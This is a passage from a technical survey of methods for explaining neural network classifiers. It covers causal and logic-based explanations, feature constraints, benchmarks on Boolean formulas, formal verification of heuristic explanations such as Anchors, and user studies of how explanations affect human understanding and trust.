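CausEx is also limited to yes/no variables, so users must first convert a salary, for example, into "high" or "not high". The largest network tested had 8,160 hidden units, in a model with only 10 variables, though network size had little effect on running time. Unlike brute force, CausEx needs the network's weights. Above all, it assumes that the causal model is correct, so its guarantee of finding every cause holds only under that model.

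### Are pixels independent?

Even researchers who work together have given different answers about whether pixels in an image are independent. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that independence between pixels "in general, is not true in practice". For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They assumed independence anyway because it makes explanations much easier to find, and called for future methods that account for these links.

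Two years later, Chockler and colleagues defended the same assumption as "an accurate depiction" of images. A classifier works on the image file rather than the cat itself, and covering the ear doesn't change the pixels that show the eye. The researchers made an exception for models said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people can name and then use them to choose a class.

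The two papers are about different interventions. If someone edits the image file, the pixels are independent, and the later paper is right. If the cat turns its head, the ear and the eye both change, and a model of that event must link their pixels. The cat's position affects both, rather than the ear causing the eye, so a good model would need a variable for the position, which isn't a pixel.

Chockler and Halpern also describe a case in which one pixel affects another. Two pixels are wired together so that the second stays off while the first is on, even if both have power, and the network labels the image "active" if either is on. The case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example. Masking the first pixel in the file changes the label, but cutting its power doesn't, because the second pixel comes on. The output of a masking tool is therefore correct for changes to the file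 but wrong as a prediction of what happens when the power is cut.

The same distinction applies to forms. It helps to separate three questions about the borrower:

| Question | What to change | What to know besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries does the network use? | Entries on the form | Nothing |
| Would the rating change if her circumstances did? | Her circumstances, and every entry that depends on them | How the features affect one another |
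| Would she be less likely to default? | Her circumstances | How the features affect one another and default |

Treating the features as independent is correct for the first question, even if they are strongly linked in the world. Algorithmic recourse and causal Shapley values address the second question. The third question isn't about the network, although people often treat an explanation of a prediction as an answer to it.

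*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used loan data to test methods for answering the first question. Changing the features that interventional Shapley values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that observational values ranked highest. The experiment measured the model's predictions, not whether the same changes would have helped anyone repay a loan.

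Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when an answer to the first question also helps answer the third. They describe the effect of changing a model's input as "inherently association" and study when it reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. Unrecorded features limit such conclusions. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction for tabular data, between the features a model uses and the features a person should change.

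### Ruling out impossible inputs

Logic-based methods handle linked features by leaving impossible inputs out of the proof. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat the classifier as undefined on such inputs. This can shorten an abductive explanation. In the earlier example, every graduate has a reference, so the degree alone explains the acceptance.

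*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extends this to contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation must guarantee the class for every possible input that shares its feature values. Changing the features in a contrastive explanation must be able to produce a possible input with another class. The hitting-set relationship between the two kinds of explanation still holds.

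Suppose a network computes whether the number of 1s among a, b and c is odd, and a and b are always equal. For the input (1,1,1), changing any one feature would change the output if there were no constraint. With the constraint, a and b can only change together, which leaves the output the same. The only contrastive explanation is therefore {c}, and c = 1 is enough to guarantee the output.

Yu and colleagues learned constraints automatically from 24 public datasets, keeping only rules with no exceptions in the training data. On new data, the rules were more than 99% accurate on average. For neural networks trained on a census dataset, the constraints cut the average size of the smallest abductive explanation from 7.5 features to 3. The smallest contrastive explanations grew from 1.4 features to 2.2.

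The constraints also improved the results for SHAP, a popular method. The features that SHAP identified as responsible for a neural network's decision were enough to guarantee that decision in 59% of cases without the constraints and 95% with them. Many of the apparent failures therefore involved inputs that the learned rules exclude.

Constraints and causal equations affect explanations in opposite ways. A constraint rules out some of the inputs that could show a change of class, so every contrastive explanation under the constraint contains all the features of one that holds without it. Causal equations let a change in one feature change others, so causes tend to include fewer features.

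### What a constraint leaves out

A logical constraint has no causal direction. Yu and colleagues give the rule "if a person is married and male, then he is a husband". This is logically equivalent to "if a person is married and not a husband, then she is female". Their program stores only one version, because both exclude the same inputs. But the two are very different as causal claims, because marrying makes a man a husband, while being married and not a husband doesn't make anyone female.

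The job applicant (1,1,1) shows how this affects an explanation. Suppose again that experience and references always have the same value. Then only four applicants are possible, and of these four the network accepts only (1,1,1).

| What we know | What could be changed to reverse the acceptance |
|---|---|
| Experience and references always coincide | {degree}; {experience, reference} |
| Experience produces references | {degree}; {experience} |
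| References lead to experience | {degree}; {reference} |

If experience produces references, removing her experience also removes the reference, and the network rejects her. Removing only the reference leaves her experience in place, and the network still accepts her. Reversing the causal direction reverses these results. All three rows allow the same four applicants, so the employer can't tell from its records which causal model is right.

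The abductive explanations under the constraint are {degree, experience} and {degree, reference}, which describe the same possible applicants. Gorji and Rubin treat such explanations as equivalent and keep either one. Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring such dependencies can produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant. Dropping one of two equivalent explanations is harmless in a proof about which applicants the network accepts, but an applicant deciding whether to seek experience or a reference needs to know which one produces the other.

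An intervention can also break a rule that a constraint holds fixed. The rule that every graduate has a reference excludes (1,0,0), so {experience, reference} is no longer a contrastive explanation. In a causal model, that set is still an actual cause of her acceptance, because an intervention can remove the reference while she keeps her degree. Whether to consider a graduate without a reference depends on whether a university could withdraw one, and we can't tell this from the records of past graduates.

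## Tests against known answers and with human readers

Anyone can check an explanation of the applicant network against its eight-row table. A network that classifies photographs has no such table, so there is usually no correct explanation to compare a tool's output with. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common substitutes. Perturbation measures include the insertion and deletion scores that Chockler and colleagues used to test ReX. The results of these measures depend on what replaces the hidden features, and different versions can give conflicting results. Localization measures compare the highlighted features with those that ought to matter. This usually requires artificial data, and even then an accurate network may rely on other features.

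Networks that compute logical formulas avoid this last problem. If a network outputs the formula's value for every combination of true and false inputs, it computes the same function as the formula on those inputs, and the formula shows which inputs matter.

### An answer key from actual causality

In 2020, Tritscher and colleagues tested explanation tools on a few hand-written formulas. They counted a variable as relevant if changing it would change the value of the part of the formula it belongs to. In "true and false", only the false variable is relevant. In "true or true", neither is, because changing either one leaves the formula true. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) argue in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* that both variables in "true or true" matter.

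They instead score each variable by its responsibility, 1/(k + 1), as in the procedure that Chockler and colleagues describe for ReX, where k counts the other changes a variable needs first. If each variable appears only once in the formula, two passes give the exact scores. The accepted applicant's formula is "degree and (experience or reference)":

1. The first pass works upwards and counts the changes needed to flip each part. Each feature needs one. "Experience or reference" needs two, because both are true. The whole formula needs one, because losing the degree is enough.
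2. The second pass works downwards and counts the other changes each feature needs first. The degree needs none, so it scores 1. Experience matters only once the reference has gone, so it scores 1/2, and so does the reference.

For other formulas, the program has to go through the whole truth table, which is possible only for small ones.

The benchmark has ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. The monotonic ones use only "and" and "or", while the others can also use "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is. For each formula, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 20 units until it made no errors. They then compared each tool's scores with the true responsibilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distribute importance identically. These are the averages for formulas with 10 variables:

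| Tool | Non-monotonic | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| DeepLift | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Saliency | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.303 | 0.206 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.342 | 0.487 |

B-ReX adapts ReX's search to tabular data. It masks groups of variables and uses earlier scores to form new groups of roughly equal importance. It had the lowest divergence at every formula size, though its lead over the gradient-based tools narrowed on non-monotonic formulas. On those formulas, its divergence rose from 0.021 with 3 variables to 0.072 with 10, while Saliency's stayed close to 0.12.

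Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated the older test, which measures how often a tool's top-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones. For "(a or b, but not both) and (c or d, but not both)", Saliency succeeded in 77% of cases, DeepLift in 73% and B-ReX in 64%. On a longer non-monotonic formula with 10 variables, B-ReX did best but succeeded in only 38% of cases.

The main weakness of the benchmark is that it uses responsibility as the correct answer, which is the quantity B-ReX estimates. Shapley values measure something else. The applicant's responsibilities, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while her Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A tool that calculated Shapley values perfectly would therefore still get less than a perfect score. The scores are useful only to someone who already accepts responsibility as the right measure.

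B-ReX masks a variable by marking it "unassigned", and the rules for this third value make "true or unassigned" true. This avoids having to choose a masking value, but an ordinary network has no such neutral input, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't explain how their trained networks handle it. The rival tools ran at their default settings, which may explain some of the poor results. In the older test on a simple "and" formula, KernelSHAP succeeded in 7% of cases and the other Shapley tool in 88%, although both estimate the same values.

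An independent benchmark, *XAI-Units* (2025), has known answers for single "and" and "or" units, but not for formulas in general, because choosing a baseline input is difficult. It therefore can't confirm B-ReX's result. Tests based on logic have the same circularity. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared feature rankings from SHAP and LIME with those from its own formal method on network intrusion data. The average rank correlations were 0.14 and 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Such low agreement shows that the tools measure different things, but not that the formal ranking is better.

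### Heuristic explanations under a verifier

A verifier can test whether a set of features is sufficient without anyone knowing the best explanation. Bassan and colleagues used one to check two popular tools, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling. The table gives the share of explanations that the verifier confirmed and the average time to produce one, along with the results for their own method, which proves sufficiency as it goes:

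| Method | Handwritten digits | Small photos | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Proof | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Most of the sampled explanations failed even though the other pixels could change by at most 1% of their range, or 0.1% for the photos. Bassan and colleagues describe the heuristic tools as faster, but on digits SIS took longer than the proof.

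Anchors only aims for sets of features that preserve the class with high probability, so one rare counterexample doesn't refute its explanation. A verifier that relies on bounds can also fail to confirm that a set is sufficient when it is. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore separates the features for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those it can't decide, and keeps both in the explanation.

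Sampling can fail even on networks that seem easy to sample. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes a single feature as input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), from an overlapping team, replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced values of the feature. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation instead of 133 to 318, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on another. The samples missed some peaks and dips. A search for the smallest sufficient set is sensitive to such errors because it stops as soon as a set appears to pass.

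In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), Anchors produced no explanation within 600 seconds for most cases in two datasets. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looked for inputs that fit Anchors rules for two different classes, the kind of incoherence that Cooper and Amgoud describe. It found such conflicts for all three datasets and all four types of model tested, including neural networks.

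Explanations proven to hold over a wider range of inputs are longer. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models with an extra small network for every pair of features. They prove that, for some fixed limit on how many features each small network can combine, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as it is for general networks. To make the search easier, they use a stricter test in which a feature outside the set can take different values in different parts of the model at once. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

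On heart disease data, explanations contained an average of 29% of the features when numerical features could vary by a tenth of a standard deviation. When numerical features could take any value in the range seen in training, this rose to 61%, and the average time rose from 131 to 303 seconds. The ordinary deletion algorithm gave smaller explanations over the full range, with 54% of the features, but it took about 47 minutes on average and finished for only 51 of 61 patients.

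### Can people predict the network's answers?

An explanation can pass a formal test without helping anyone. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2024 survey found that user studies often disagree about the effects of explanations on trust, understanding and performance. Many earlier experiments used images, where people can rely on their own vision, or compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones.

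Baer and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment with 200 people. Each graph was a random line of 200 points with a peak or valley added, and a simulated AI classified the graph by which one it contained. Highlighting showed where to look, but not whether the added shape was a peak or a valley. Because the researchers had built the graphs, they could shift the highlighting by an exact amount. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

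| Highlighting that was correct | Predictions that were right | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse when the highlighting was 70% accurate than when it was 100% accurate, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Even with perfect highlighting, some people did very well while others did little better than guessing. Small improvements in an explanation's accuracy may therefore make no difference to its readers. The experiment can't show how much harm an insufficient Anchors rule does, since a rule can fail on one rare input and still point to the right features.

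In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual describes one altered house that the model would value at €50,000 less, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature.

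Only people with interval counterfactuals estimated the true prices significantly better than those without an explanation. The paper calls this clear evidence that intervals are superior, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not significant. In the next task, participants predicted the model's answer for new houses without seeing an explanation first, and no group did better than the one that had never seen any. The intervals helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that they taught people how the model works.

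People can also reason differently with rules than with weights. In interviews for *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who had seen a decision tree tried to follow its conditions one by one, but some remembered the wrong feature or threshold. Those who had seen weights often estimated the total roughly or looked only at whether each feature counted for or against the decision. The interviewers guided some of the answers, so the interviews don't measure which format leads to more accurate predictions.

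### Trust when the AI is wrong

In the last part of the house-price study, participants chose between giving their own estimate and letting the AI answer. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they had full information about the house. Choosing the AI probably helped them, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether people knew when to trust it.

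*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer. People with no experience of AI who saw a written explanation switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. More experienced people did better with text, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. But with bar charts, they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

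Showing people similar past cases may work better. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which people classified rows of data or short texts with an AI's help. Showing them similar past cases improved their overall performance, but highlighting the important features did not.

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of automated devices in a study with 17 people. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. These results are only weak evidence about which format to offer, because the sample was small and they don't include a measure of accuracy. None of these experiments gave people a proved explanation, so they don't show whether a guarantee helps readers.

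### Access, guarantees and speed

The times in the table below come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful. Network size doesn't reliably predict the time either. Bassan and colleagues' network for traffic signs has about a seventh as many weights as their network for photos, but its proofs took nearly nine times as long, partly because they covered larger changes to the pixels.

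| Method | Access | Inputs covered | Guarantee | Largest network tested | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Black-box | One image with parts masked | The pixels restore the class on that background | ConvNeXt-Large and ViT | About 6 s |
| Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals | Grey-box | One altered input | That input gets the desired class | Small networks for tables | – |
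| Anchors, as tested by Bassan and colleagues | Black-box | Sampled inputs | Probably sufficient, without proof | About 4 million weights | 0.1 to 1.2 s |
| Proofs on merged networks, from Bassan and colleagues | White-box | Pixel changes of up to 0.1% or 1% | Sufficient and minimal | About 4 million weights | 2 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| FAME | White-box | Pixel changes of up to 2/255 | Sufficient | ResNet-2B | 32 minutes |
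| Space explanations | White-box | All inputs | Sufficient | 14 layers, with 50 units per hidden layer | Limit of 5 to 15 minutes |
| Additive models with pairs, from Refaeli and colleagues | White-box | Small changes to numerical features | Sufficient, and smallest under a stricter test | 465 small networks added together | 26 s to 15 minutes |
| CausEx | White-box, plus a causal model | All interventions in that model | Finds every actual cause | 8,160 hidden units | 34.5 s with 28 variables and 480 hidden units |
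| NeuroLogic | White-box | Training and test examples | None beyond measured fidelity | DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters | 17 s for a full set of rules on MAGIC |
| Activation patching | White-box | Chosen pairs of texts | None beyond those texts | Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters | – |
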